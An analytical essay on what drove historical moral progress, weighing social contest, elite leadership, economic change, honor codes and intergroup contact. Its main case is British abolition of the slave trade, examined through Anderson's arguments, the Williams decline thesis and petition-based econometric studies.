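# What Drove Moral Progress: Contest from Below, Elites, Economics, Honor or Contact

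## What are the rival explanations, and how could one be shown to matter most?

Moral progress is a change in a society's norms, practices or laws that makes them morally better. The usual examples are the abolition of slavery, the spread of democracy and the growth of gay rights, and *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the subject, opens with them. Scholars disagree about what caused these changes. Some credit the dissidents who argued, petitioned and rebelled. Others credit ministers and wealthy patrons, economic change, shifts in what people thought honorable, or everyday contact with people society had excluded.

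People made strong arguments against slavery long before it was abolished, so it is hard to explain abolition by saying that people heard good arguments and changed their minds. In the fourth century Gregory, bishop of Nyssa in what is now Turkey, preached a sermon attacking the ownership of human beings. *The ‘Whole Humanity’* (2009), a study of Gregory's critique, finds no condemnation of slavery to match it in any surviving ancient text. Huffmaster (2019) cautions that Gregory was no abolitionist and was making a theological point, with slavery as a foil for God's authority. Four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, were plainer in 1688, when they wrote a petition asking their own religious meeting to abolish slavery. The National Park Service's *Germantown Quaker Petition Against Slavery* describes it as the first protest of its kind by a religious body in the English colonies. In the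 transcription in *1688 Germantown Quaker Petition Against Slavery*, the four point out that colonists dreaded being captured at sea and sold in Turkey, and ask how the colonists' own trade was any better. Parliament ended the British slave trade 119 years after the petition.

By the end, others shared these views. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown says in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that almost every ethical and spiritual system has in some form described slavery as against nature, but that people horrified by the trade mostly went on with their lives. Brown compares them to people today who think it cruel to eat animals and eat them anyway. The arguments against slavery did improve in the eighteenth century. An old legal defense held that slaves were war captives whose lives their captors had spared, and by mid-century that had begun to look like a convenient fiction. Still, *Recent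 Work on Moral Revolutions*, a survey by Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues, reports that the philosophers it covers agree rational argument alone never brings about a moral revolution. Something else must therefore explain why Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807 rather than a century earlier.

We can look for the causes of moral progress without settling what it ultimately is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* sets out two positions. Some philosophers think moral progress consists in discovering objective moral truths, and others think it consists in solving the practical problems of living together. Philosophers on both sides count the end of slavery as progress. How broadly the term is defined matters more. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell would reserve it for improvements that people made through their moral capacities, while Sauer's *Moral Teleology*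 (2023) also includes morally welcome changes that came about in other ways. The broader definition suits a causal inquiry better, because the narrower one would rule out some economic explanations from the start.

### Five explanations

Contest means open argument, organized dissent and resistance by people outside the ruling group, from pamphlets and petitions to strikes and revolts. For example, British abolitionists circulated a diagram of the slave ship Brookes with 454 people packed into its hold. The campaigner Thomas Clarkson reported that it instantly horrified everyone who saw it, though he was not a neutral judge of the campaign's success. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that such pressure can correct the moral judgment of the powerful as well as force them to act.

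In the elite leadership explanation, people who already hold power, such as ministers, judges, party leaders and wealthy patrons, begin or decide the change. The usual example is William Wilberforce, the evangelical member of Parliament. An essay from the Acton Institute describes how he brought the demand for abolition of the slave trade into Parliament in the 1780s, kept it alive through the 1790s and took the opportunity to act in 1807. That same year, he also wrote that slavery itself ought to continue for a while.

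According to economic explanations, changes in production, wealth or who gains from a practice made the moral change possible or profitable. Sauer cites research describing the washing machine and other household appliances as "engines of liberation" because they freed women from hours of housework. The example fits women's paid work better than the vote, since British and American women won the vote before most households owned such machines.

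An honor code is a group's shared rules about what earns its members respect or shame. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argued in *The Honor Code* (2010) that moral revolutions happen when a group reinterprets those rules. English gentlemen fought duels to protect their honor, and stopped as a new idea of gentlemanly honor took hold. In his account, a practice can survive long-familiar moral objections and end when it becomes embarrassing.

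Many psychologists think that intergroup contact, meaning personal dealings between members of different groups, reduces prejudice under suitable conditions. A man who learns that a colleague of ten years is gay may find it hard to keep his old opinions about gay people. Mere exposure to another group reduces prejudice less. The philosopher Peter Railton, quoted by Sauer, says that contact works best when people pursue a common goal, each contribute something to it, and have to see things from the other side.

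It now matters for AI which of these causes contributed most to moral progress. What one might call the decentralist argument holds that AI spread among many users, each served as they wish, keeps moral progress possible because it preserves contest. If contest was only a minor cause of past progress, that argument is much weaker.

Philosophers have given the matter less attention than one might expect. Sauer remarks that theories of progress explain what moral progress is and which changes qualify, and have less to say about what causes it. Sauer's own list has five mechanisms:

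- Material mechanisms are new sources of energy, larger groups and new technology. Sauer calls growth in group size perhaps the most important driver of all.
- Functional mechanisms are new ways of holding a society together. When tradition no longer tells people how to cooperate, they have to give one another reasons, and rank counts for less in that exchange.
- Epistemic mechanisms are gains in knowledge and consistency. Sauer puts contact here, as a way of learning facts about other people.
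- Social movements press the claims of people whose interests existing institutions neglect.
- Experiments in living show that an alternative works. Sauer's example is sugar production in the West Indies, where observers could compare Cuba's slaves with Jamaica's free workers.

The list groups causes differently from the five explanations. Contest appears under both the movements and the epistemic mechanisms, elites get a brief mention as people who may want freedom from stifling norms, and honor has no heading of its own. The causes also work over very different timescales. Group size has been growing for some ten thousand years, so it may help explain why large societies developed impartial rules, but it cannot explain much about a vote in Parliament in 1807. Jamaica's plantations had a free workforce only after Britain had emancipated the slaves, so the Jamaican comparison could influence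 later abolitions but not the British one.

### The three cases and their stages

Britain went through all three changes, and most of the dates in the outline below are British. The entries from other countries mark early or especially influential steps.

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| **Slavery** | |
| 1807 | Parliament abolishes the British slave trade |
| 1833 | Parliament votes to end slavery in most of the empire; a compulsory "apprenticeship" binds most of the freed people until 1838 |
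| **The franchise (the right to vote)** | |
| 1832 | The first Reform Act gives the vote to more men of property, and for the first time expressly limits it to men |
| 1867, 1884 | Two further acts bring in many working men, first in the towns and then in the countryside |
| 1893 | New Zealand becomes the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections |
| 1918 | Britain gives the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to women over 30 who meet a property test |
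| 1920 | The United States bars the states from denying the vote on account of sex |
| 1928 | British women gain the vote on the same terms as men |
| **Gay rights** | |
| 1967 | England and Wales decriminalize private sex between men over 21 |
| 2001 | The Netherlands becomes the first country to open marriage to same-sex couples |
| 2003 | The US Supreme Court strikes down the remaining state laws against gay sex |
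| 2013 | Parliament legalizes same-sex marriage in England and Wales |
| 2015 | The US Supreme Court extends same-sex marriage to every state |

Each change had four stages: first dissent, mass support, legal change and general acceptance. Legal change dominates outlines like this one partly because laws are easy to date. But different causes can matter most at different stages, as they did in the British campaign against the slave trade.

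The first dissent came largely from Quakers. Brown thinks that they were initially concerned with their own distinctiveness, that giving up slaveholding became a test of what it meant to be a Quaker, and that purists could win such a fight because the Quakers had no fixed orthodoxy. The historian Orville Vernon Burton dates the first British abolitionist organization, also a Quaker one, to 1783. Contest is the natural explanation for the mass support that came after 1787, when a broader committee took the cause to the public. Legal change needed votes in Parliament and people like Wilberforce to gather them. General acceptance abroad then owed a great deal to British power. Brown says that Portugal, France and the Netherlands gave up their slave trades under diplomatic or military pressure after Napoleon's defeat in 1815. Brown also claims that no country abolished slavery without Britain's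 example or force. That seems too strong, since the slaves of Haiti had freed themselves by revolution before Britain abolished even the slave trade.

A historian who credits Quaker piety and a historian who credits the Royal Navy may both be right, about different decades. Distinguishing between periods also partly resolves a disagreement about how fast moral change happens. Appiah describes moral revolutions that happened astonishingly fast, while the philosopher Robert Baker says many generations can pass between a new idea and a change in a community's behavior. Klenk and colleagues suggest that a revolution can develop slowly and still change behavior suddenly.

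### What would make one cause the main driver

The main driver of a change is the factor without which the change would most likely have failed, come much later or taken a worse form. This is a weaker requirement than sufficiency, since a sufficient cause produces the result by itself, and probably nothing in the history of abolition did that. A necessary cause is one without which the result could not have happened, even if other causes were also needed.

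Brown says that the American Revolution created the conditions for the antislavery movement but did not cause it. In the 1770s American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery, and the British blamed American planters. Very little changed in the short term, so the quarrel was not enough by itself. Yet Brown doubts that slavery would have become a political issue in the same way without it, because almost everyone in the empire except the slaves had profited from keeping quiet.

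Several factors can be necessary at once, so the test is harder to use than it looks. It helps to ask whether something else would have taken a missing factor's place. Brown guesses that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at the age of six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one. On that guess, Clarkson mattered a good deal but was not the main driver. Whether the movement as a whole was replaceable is a much bigger question. There may be no single answer for all three cases. The philosopher Cecilie Eriksen, whose work Klenk and colleagues review, argues that moral revolutions have no one recurring cause. Hermann (2019), in *The dynamics of moral progress*, does name a "main motor", but it broadly covers the social, economic and epistemic conditions in which people judge their society's practices.

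Imagined histories are not enough on their own to support this argument. Sauer gives the example of a dispute over whether sexism lies mainly in attitudes or in institutions. One side imagines that the attitudes vanish overnight but the unequal institutions persist, while the other imagines that the institutions are reformed overnight but the attitudes rebuild the old inequality. Sauer rightly calls this a draw, because each side has imagined its own result.

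*Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024) describes what evidence of a cause must show. The paper challenges the claim that moral reasoning causes moral progress, but its requirements apply equally to all five explanations. The supposed cause must go together with the change, it must come first, and no third factor, or confounder, may be producing both. In the paper's example, a man who keeps his phone in his breast pocket gets lung cancer, but he keeps it there because his other pockets are full of cigarettes, which also cause the cancer.

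The order of events is especially hard to establish for contact. People with gay friends are less prejudiced on average, but this may be partly because people who have already lost their prejudice are readier to make gay friends. Contest has a similar problem, since a speaker may join a cause only once it is clearly winning. Confounders could also make campaigns look more powerful than they were. For example, rising prosperity might make people both more generous toward outsiders and more inclined to join campaigns.

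The size of a cause's effect also matters. Rehren and Blunden ask whether moral reasoning would count as an important cause of the decline in homophobia if it accounted for a tenth of the change in attitudes, or for half a percent. They settle on a modest standard, under which a cause is important if the change would have noticeably slowed or stalled without it. A cause would have to meet a stricter standard to count as the main driver.

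Historians cannot rerun 1832 without the protests, but they can sometimes use a natural experiment, in which chance or an outside event exposes some people or places to a cause and not others, so that researchers can compare them. In 1969 the United States began to draft men for the Vietnam War by drawing birth dates at random. Men born on 14 September, the first date drawn, differed on average from men born a day later only in their risk of being called up. If the two groups later differed by more than luck would explain, the draft lottery was the likely reason. Few natural experiments are this clean. When the outside event is a bad harvest or a change of border, researchers have to argue that the places it affected were otherwise similar to the places it did not.

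Often chance influences a suspected cause without fully determining it. An instrumental variable is a measurable influence of this kind, such as rain on the day of a demonstration. Comparing towns with large and small marches would mislead, because those with large marches probably sympathized with the movement already. But rain keeps some people at home whatever their town thinks. Suppose dry towns average 1,000 marchers and otherwise similar wet towns average 600, and support for the movement later stands at 42 percent in the dry towns and 40 percent in the wet ones. Dividing the 2-point gap in support by the 400-person gap in attendance gives an estimated effect of half a percentage point for every 100 marchers.

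The calculation depends on three assumptions. Rain must reduce attendance, which researchers can check. After allowing for differences in climate, rain must also be unrelated to a town's politics. Finally, rain must affect later support only through the march, which no test can fully establish. If the same storm ruined crops, anger about food prices could account for part of the gap. Even a sound estimate covers only the marchers whom the weather could keep at home. It measures the effect of a somewhat larger march and cannot show what would have happened with no movement at all.

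## Why do some philosophers think contest improves moral judgment?

A natural experiment might show that a march changed people's opinions, but not that the new opinions were better. Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argues that we can expect some improvement when the pressure comes from people harmed by the existing rules. Her argument starts with how power affects the people who hold it.

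### Power and self-serving reasoning

Power is unaccountable when the people subject to it cannot make its holder answer for how he uses it, as in the extreme case of a slaveholder. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, Anderson holds that people with such power find it extraordinarily hard to distinguish what they want from what is right. In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, the philosopher Agnes Tam explains how the powerful distort the facts, or the moral principle itself, until the principle requires less of them or no longer applies to them, often without realizing it.

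Anderson's main example is the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher who sincerely opposed slavery. He believed slavery violated universal human rights but wanted to spread emancipation over decades. He imagined that slaves freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, and that the plantation economy would collapse. He also imagined that their former masters, who had raped and murdered slaves, could teach them to use freedom responsibly. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast episode *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson contrasts this with his position on women, who he thought should have the vote and all other equal rights immediately because society was violating their rights too.

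The contrast suggests bias, although power alone does not explain it well. French men had much unaccountable power over women, so Condorcet should have found reasons to delay women's rights too. Anderson adds that he was isolated from the slaves, which may explain more than power does, since he lived among women but an ocean away from the plantations. He may also have made an honest mistake about what slavery had done to its victims, since other opponents of slavery believed that it had left the slaves unready for freedom.

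Anderson thinks pure argument rarely corrects this kind of bias. In the American debate over slavery, both sides accepted the Golden Rule and the equality of human beings before God, but disagreed about what these principles implied for slavery. Asking slaveholders to imagine themselves enslaved, much as the Germantown Quakers had asked their fellow colonists to do in 1688, did not settle the matter either. Slaveholders wrote that their slaves were happier than Northern wage workers, because a master would not turn his slaves out when the price of cotton fell.

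Anderson answers the slaveholders by pointing to what people did. Slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not travel south and ask to be enslaved. In Anderson's view, slaves declared with every act of resistance that they did not accept the system. Their refusal matters because Anderson is a contractualist, someone who thinks the principles of right and wrong are those that everyone could agree to live by. If so, a philosopher cannot discover them alone, because what other people can accept is partly a question of fact.

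### Pressure from below

Anderson uses the word "contention", which is close to what this report calls contest, for all the ways people complain about rules, demand new ones and interfere with the working of old ones. Petitions, local committees, slogans and lawsuits are among the milder forms. In *Interview by Simon Cushing* (2014), Anderson credits the British abolitionists with inventing the social movement by combining such methods. They also told their members how each legislator had voted. Boycotts, strikes and blocked streets are more disruptive. Slaves contended by walking off the plantation without a pass, breaking tools, or killing and roasting one of the master's pigs. Escape and armed revolt are the most extreme forms.

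Disruption matters because the powerful can otherwise ignore criticism. Anderson says that Southern defenders of segregation were happy to let people talk forever. Boycotts and street protests made ordinary business difficult, and television showed the rest of the country how violent the system was. Northern businesses then worried about their reputations and pressed the Southern branches of department stores to desegregate. This example supports Anderson's claim that disruption forces action, but it is weaker evidence that disruption improves judgment, because a store owner could desegregate to protect sales without learning anything about justice.

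Resistance can also give the authorities information. In the French Caribbean and the American South, slaves escaped, broke tools and defended themselves against violent masters. According to Tam's summary of Anderson, this made the masters' abuses hard for officials to overlook, and they responded by granting slaves certain rights, including the right not to work on Saturday afternoons and the right to make formal complaints about abuse. These concessions were small, and officials who wanted only to keep order might have made them too.

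Finally, people who resist can disprove claims about themselves. Apologists for slavery said that Black people were unfit for freedom. Slaves who freed themselves and Black soldiers who fought showed white people evidence against this claim.

Black abolitionists also changed the goal of abolitionism. White abolitionists tended to describe slavery as cruelty and deprivation, and concluded that white people owed slaves sympathy and protection. Black abolitionists demanded full political and legal rights. I think this is Anderson's best example of contest improving moral judgment, because the two goals lead to different laws. For example, a ban on flogging might satisfy someone who pities slaves, even though the slaves would still be enslaved.

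### Experiments in living

Anderson also thinks that societies learn through experiments in living, which are new social arrangements that people test by living under them. Anderson points out that people often regret important decisions even after deliberating carefully. Imagining how a whole society would work under different rules is harder still, so Anderson gives less weight to conclusions that philosophers reach by imagination alone.

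The end of slavery began several such experiments. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, examines Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, where people had to work out what free labor would mean in practice. Former slaves and white observers often disagreed about the results. Many freed people grew a variety of crops to feed themselves instead of concentrating on sugar. They also worked shorter hours, which gave them time to recover from injuries and be with their families. White observers concluded from the lower production and shorter hours that freed people were lazy or incapable of freedom. Yet many of the same observers admired men who were their own bosses, which was what freed people wanted to be.

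People must agree on what an experiment of this kind is testing before it can settle much. If planters alone choose the measure, a fall in sugar production counts as failure, but if freed people have a say, a family that grows its own food and answers to no overseer may count as success. Anderson therefore wants everyone affected to help design the experiment and interpret it. Anderson concludes that in all three countries, freed people's participation led to more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have given them, and partly corrected racist beliefs about them. The correction did not always last. In the American South, white governments later took the vote away from most Black men.

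Anderson compares these methods with the double-blind trials that medical researchers use to guard against wishful thinking. A trial gives us more reason to trust a result, though it does not guarantee that the result is true. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) uses the same idea to avoid a circular argument. If we call a change progress only because it produced our own values, we have assumed what we wanted to show. Anderson proposes that we look at how the change came about, and trust it more if the process reduced bias or tested new rules in practice.

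### Movements as a form of inquiry

Anderson mainly describes how movements correct the biases of the powerful. In *Making Space for Justice*, the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argues that they also produce moral knowledge that philosophers lacked, through what she calls "engaged moral inquiry." A movement has to persuade people that a situation is unjust, that a reasonable remedy exists and that it is achievable. Sometimes it must first find words for the injustice. For example, the term "sexual harassment," which American feminists began using in the 1970s, gave women a common name for something many of them had experienced separately.

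Moody-Adams thinks movements have taught us that justice requires "humane regard," a combination of compassion and respect. She argues that utilitarian, Kantian and other familiar moral theories have never adequately accounted for some of its most important elements. The dispute among abolitionists illustrates the idea well, since pity for slaves was compassion without much respect. It is harder to show that movements discovered the combination, because philosophers and religious writers had discussed both compassion and respect for centuries. Movements may have contributed more by showing people whom they had left out.

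### Causing change and improving it

The claim that contest causes moral change is easily confused with the separate claim that contest makes the change likely to be an improvement. A movement could be very effective and make society worse. Careful discussion could also improve the judgment of everyone who took part without having any effect on the law.

Anderson accepts that contest does not always improve moral judgment. When the interviewer Simon Cushing remarked that the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, had adopted the abolitionists' methods, Anderson replied that social movements are not inherently progressive, either in their aims or as ways of learning. Anderson suggests asking whether a movement speaks truth to power. But people in almost any movement can believe that they are challenging the powerful, so this test requires an independent way of deciding who holds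 power over whom. Moody-Adams also distinguishes progressive movements from regressive ones, which often begin as a backlash and draw on panic and fear.

The argument from bias therefore supports a fairly narrow version of the second claim. Contest is likely to improve a society's rules when people who are harmed by them, and previously had no say in them, make themselves heard. These people have their own interests and can be wrong, but they know things about their condition that the powerful do not. The argument applies less clearly to campaigns on behalf of others, and Tam objects that enslaved people took little direct part in the British movement.

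The argument applies least to animals and infants, who cannot organize a movement, yet legislatures have passed laws against cruelty to both. Anderson could reasonably reply that advocates contested the old rules on their behalf, but that would mean the victims of an injustice do not always need to take part in correcting it.

### Two rival views

Some philosophers accept that contest occurred but doubt that it was the main cause of progress. Julia Hermann, who calls the social, economic and epistemic conditions of moral judgment the "main motor", developed this view largely as a criticism of Moody-Adams's earlier work. In Hermann's reading, Moody-Adams held that philosophers and others gain new moral insights, engaged inquirers spread them, and people such as policymakers and teachers put them into practice. Hermann objects in *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* that policymakers and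 teachers also gain insights through their work. Beliefs and practices change each other, and Hermann would speak of moral progress proper only when both have improved.

The philosopher Nigel Pleasants applies a similar view to slavery. For most of history, people regarded slavery as a natural and inevitable part of society. Radical moral criticism of it emerged toward the end of the eighteenth century, and slavery had mostly ended about a hundred years later. Pleasants argues that moral criticism alone was not enough to end it. In his view, the rise of wage labor as a workable alternative also mattered, because it let people seriously imagine doing without slaves.

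Slaves had resisted for thousands of years, so resistance alone cannot explain why abolition came when it did. Anderson can answer that the organized mass movement was new, but economic conditions may help explain why that movement appeared in Britain in the 1780s. *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, a study of British abolitionism published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, uses data on antislavery petitions to argue that industrial change shifted power toward groups that had different values and little economic interest in the existing order, and that these groups could then mobilize. If that is right, economic change worked partly through contest, so the two are not simply competing explanations.

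Other philosophers give more credit to reasoning. Peter Singer, in *The Expanding Circle*, argues that people who have to justify their conduct to others must give reasons that do not simply favor themselves. Once they accept that their own interests count for no more than their neighbors', they have no good reason to discount the interests of those outside the group. Michael Huemer argues that many societies have moved toward liberal values over the centuries because people are gradually discovering moral truths, with less biased individuals seeing them first and then persuading others. Sauer rejects the broader argument that growing moral agreement is evidence of objective moral truths. Sauer sees strong evidence that cultures shared basic moral values all along, which would leave no convergence to explain.

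Anderson's best reply to Singer and Huemer is that people had good arguments against slavery long before abolition, and that even Condorcet, who accepted the right principle, drew the wrong conclusion from it. Anderson also doubts that famous thinkers were as far ahead of everyone else as they seem. When John Stuart Mill proposed in the British Parliament that women be given the vote, other members laughed at him. But Mill was already part of a wider popular push for democracy, and Anderson says Harriet Taylor, the writer he later married, was critical in converting him to feminism. Anderson thinks philosophers like Mill often take ideas already circulating among ordinary people and make them more rigorous.

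I don't think the example of Mill settles the matter. Huemer could say it fits his account well, since Mill saw the truth early and most of his colleagues did not. Taylor belonged to an excluded group, but she changed Mill's mind by talking and writing to him, with no boycott or riot. The two sides also overlap, since a petition contains arguments and a speech at a mass meeting may persuade people as well as frighten ministers. They disagree mainly about how far the same arguments would have got without pressure behind them.

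Historical evidence can help with that disagreement. If reasoning was the main cause of moral progress, powerful people should often have changed their minds before they faced serious disruption, and given similar reasons in private letters and in public. If pressure was the main cause, concessions should tend to follow petitions, strikes or revolts, and places with more unrest should change sooner than otherwise similar places. Records of who signed petitions and where they lived can show whether economic change helped people mobilize.

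Historical evidence can help test explanations of why abolition happened, but it can't settle the moral question of whether equal rights were a better goal than kindness to slaves. The simplest economic explanation is that Britain gave up the slave trade because slavery had become unprofitable. If so, Britain's sugar colonies should have been in decline before 1807, which historians can check.

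## Did Britain abolish slavery because it no longer paid?

The best-known economic explanation of abolition comes from Eric Williams, a historian who later became the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago. Williams thought that material interests were the main cause. John Stuart Mill had credited "the spread of moral convictions" with ending slavery, and according to The New York Review of Books, Williams examined in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) whether such convictions could override material interests.

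### The decline thesis

In Williams's account, profits from the slave trade and the plantations helped pay for Britain's first factories, but industry then outgrew the colonies. Tariffs protected British planters from foreign competition in the home sugar market, and manufacturers who wanted to sell abroad came to see colonial monopolies as an obstacle. Competition from other producers, including Brazil and the French colony of Saint-Domingue (now Haiti), also made British colonial sugar less profitable. Williams reported that Jamaican planters abandoned 65 plantations between 1799 and 1807. He concluded that overproduction of sugar in the colonies led Britain to abolish the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833.

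The historian Seymour Drescher replied to Williams in *Econocide* (1977), whose title describes abolition as economic suicide. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), by the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, draws on Drescher's figures. British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising. Trade with these Caribbean colonies made up 21 percent of all British overseas trade in 1803–07, its highest share ever, though on Williams's account it should have been falling. Saint-Domingue was also no longer much of a rival, since its slaves had revolted in 1791.

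The decline came after abolition. Over the next 35 years, the British West Indies' sugar output fell by almost a quarter, while rival producers that still imported slaves more than tripled theirs. By 1850 British colonies grew only 15 percent of the world's sugar.

A defender of Williams could say that he was mainly interested in relative decline. The colonies could keep growing and still matter less to Britain if industry grew faster. This is a better argument, but the 21 percent figure counts against it too, at least for trade. The argument works better for 1833, when the colonies were weaker, although Parliament had helped weaken them by cutting off their supply of new slaves. The historian Katie Donington, in *‘Slavery had gone unchallenged for two centuries’* (2026), a collection of short essays, says that exhausted soil hurt older colonies such as Jamaica, but British Guiana remained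 highly profitable until abolition.

Kaufmann and Pape described the decline thesis as discredited. But James Walvin, another contributor to the collection, says an economic explanation of abolition has become the general consensus this century. He complains that it leaves out a broad change in British attitudes to cruelty.

Leon-Ablan (2026), in *Geopolitics and institutional change*, proposes an economic motive that does not require decline. British victories in the Napoleonic Wars brought new Caribbean colonies into the empire, with plenty of undeveloped sugar land and the same favorable tariffs as the old colonies. Planters in the old colonies had reason to fear this competition, and ending the slave trade would slow it by depriving the new colonies of labor. Between December 1806 and February 1807, many members of Parliament (MPs) with ties to the Caribbean economy moved toward abolition.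 Leon-Ablan estimates that continuing the slave trade would have made sugar much cheaper and plantations much less profitable.

If this is right, abolition benefited some planters financially even though it was expensive for Britain as a whole. That would help explain why resistance collapsed so quickly in 1807. It is less likely to explain why the bill passed. The Commons approved it by 283 votes to 16 at the main vote in February, and MPs with Caribbean interests were probably too few to reverse that result. Abolitionists had also brought the question to Parliament before most of these conquests. For the later period, Leon Ablan (2024) finds that slave revolts lowered the value of slaves, which made their owners readier to accept abolition.

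Many people with no money in sugar had also defended the slave colonies. Petley (2015) explains that they valued the West Indian trade partly because its merchant ships supplied the Royal Navy with experienced sailors in wartime. By 1807, the Haitian Revolution, the naval victory at Trafalgar in 1805 and better abolitionist arguments had weakened this case. Britain could therefore have become more willing to give up the slave trade while it was still profitable.

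### What abolition cost

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain an average of 1.78 percent of its national income every year from 1808 to 1867. They also estimate that about 5,000 British people died in it, mainly from disease. Their breakdown of the economic cost covers much more than the navy:

| Source of loss | Yearly average, as a percentage of national income |
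|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Lost slave trade, including goods sold to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |

These items add up to 1.95 percent. The published total of 1.78 percent leaves out exports to West Africa, perhaps because they overlap with the goods sold to slave traders.

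The historian Alan Lester objects to campaigners who treat the total as the cost of the Royal Navy's patrols. The patrols fall under the smallest item in the table, and the two largest items are business that Britain gave up. Lester also cites the historian David Eltis's calculation that Britain spent almost as much suppressing the slave trade between 1816 and 1862 as it had earned from it over an equally long period before 1807. But the earlier profits were a larger share of national income, and Britain had been profiting from the trade for some two hundred years.

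Lester's criticism matters a great deal for how much credit Britain deserves, but less for Williams's thesis, because giving up a profitable business is a cost whether or not the government pays it. A bigger difficulty is that Kaufmann and Pape measure what happened after 1807. Many people in Britain expected at the time that other countries would soon abolish their own slave trades, so MPs did not knowingly vote for sixty years of losses.

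Later votes are therefore more informative about motives, because by then MPs could see what the policy was costing. *The Long Campaign* (2025), by the economists Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, examines votes on whether to end the naval patrols. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the paper found that ideology, meaning principled opposition to the slave trade, was the dominant factor in support for the patrols. At their peak, around 1850, the patrols occupied more than 14 percent of the Royal Navy's fleet. They captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but reduced the trade only modestly. The trade fell sharply when Brazil, the biggest remaining market, passed a law against it in 1850.

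MPs had also heard the argument for ending the patrols. A parliamentary committee concluded in its *Second Report* on the slave trade that force could not suppress the trade, and declined to recommend continuing the existing system. In 1850 Parliament defeated a motion by the MP William Hutt to end them, according to Sullivan's *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*. Critics were still making the same case in 1858, when an MP quoted a naval captain's evidence that anyone with money could get slaves as easily as barrels of sugar (Hansard, *The Slave Trade Resolution*).

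This is good evidence that many MPs would pay for a moral cause, though some may have voted mainly to keep the government in office, since the prime minister, Lord John Russell, had threatened to resign over Hutt's motion. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the abolitionists acted more to root out corruption in English society, including the slave trade, than out of concern for Africans, and that they got their way when governments needed their political support.

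### Free labor and wider markets

Some historians connect capitalism with abolition without claiming that abolition was profitable. David Brion Davis argued that the new industrialists depended on legally free people working for wages, the opposite of slavery. Condemning slavery helped make wage labor look like freedom, even where factory conditions were harsh. One of his examples is Josiah Wedgwood, a pottery manufacturer and prominent abolitionist who ran his works autocratically. Davis thought the motive of men like Wedgwood was largely unconscious, not a cynical wish to protect their profits. He also thought that people lower down the social scale adopted the industrialists' outlook partly because they hoped to rise.

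Thomas Haskell replied in 1985 that markets changed people's sense of responsibility, and that class interest explained this change poorly. A merchant who signs a contract has to keep promises to strangers and think about the distant effects of his actions. Haskell thought that doing this every day made people more likely to see remote suffering as something they could prevent. His example was a starving stranger in a far-off country. Most of us feel little guilt about not travelling there to help, but we would feel much more if there were an easy way to help. By this reasoning, people could have pitied slaves for centuries without feeling responsible for them.

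Davis's theory implies that factory owners should have been especially prominent among abolitionists, while Haskell's implies that long-distance merchants should have been prominent too, unless their own investments in slavery held them back. Haskell's theory does not easily explain why the Netherlands, a highly commercial country, did not abolish slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863. Davis's theory is hard to test because an industrialist with an unconscious class motive would have signed the same petition as one with a sincere moral conviction.

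### Industry and the petitions

The political scientists Valentín Figueroa and Vasiliki Fouka offer a third account in *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (2023). They agree with Williams that income from slavery mattered and with Davis that industrialists had distinctive values. But they put most weight on the shift in power toward industrialists as their wealth grew.

They set this out in a simple model. In slightly simplified notation, a group joins the campaign against slavery when

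v > s + c/d

Here v is the value the group places on abolition, s is the income it would lose, c is the cost of campaigning, and d is how much the group's participation raises the chance of success. Suppose a group values abolition at 10 and would lose 4 in income, for a net gain of 6. Campaigning costs 1. If the group's participation raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, its expected gain is 0.6, which is less than the cost, so it stays out. If new factories make the group rich enough to raise the chance by 25 points, its expected gain is 1.5 and it joins.

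The cost of campaigning also falls as more people take part. If it falls to 0.5, even a group that can raise the chance by only 10 points will join. In the model, Quakers therefore act first because their convictions are unusually strong, followed by industrialists and then the rest of the middle class. Figueroa and Fouka designed the model to match this known sequence, so the evidence for it has to come from their data rather than from the match.

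They collected 12,124 antislavery petitions sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833 and assigned them to 9,134 parishes in England and Wales. No one recorded how industrial each parish was in each year, so they used two substitute measures. The first combines the share of a parish lying over coal-bearing rock with the growth of coal consumption in England. The second combines the number of water mills a parish had in the fifteenth century with the growth of English industrial output. Old mills help indicate where industry grew because the textile industry later relied on water power and the skills of mill builders.

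The analysis compares each parish with itself over time, which removes the influence of its fixed characteristics. It also removes changes that affected the whole country in a given year. Over the period, petitioning grew by 19.4 percent more in parishes with the most coal than in those with none, and by 21 percent more in parishes with ten old mills than in those with none. Allowing for geography reduced the coal estimate by about a third and the mill estimate by about a fifth. These percentages are rough because most parishes sent no petition in most years, and Figueroa and Fouka had to add one to every count before taking logarithms.

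Places with medieval mills might have differed from other places in ways that also affected later petitioning, so Figueroa and Fouka used an instrumental variable, the method illustrated earlier with rain and marches. A good site for a mill needs a large flow of water and a slope. They allowed for flow and slope separately, and used only the combination of the two to predict where mills stood. The estimated effect of industry was again positive, but roughly 15 to 20 times as large as before. They suggest several reasons, including poor records of medieval mills and a stronger effect in places that had mills only because the terrain suited them. Such a large jump is a reason to trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

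Industrial places also sent more petitions for parliamentary reform and for the rights of Catholics, but they did not send more petitions defending slavery or the slave trade. This suggests that industry was linked to support for particular causes, not just to larger populations that petitioned more about everything.

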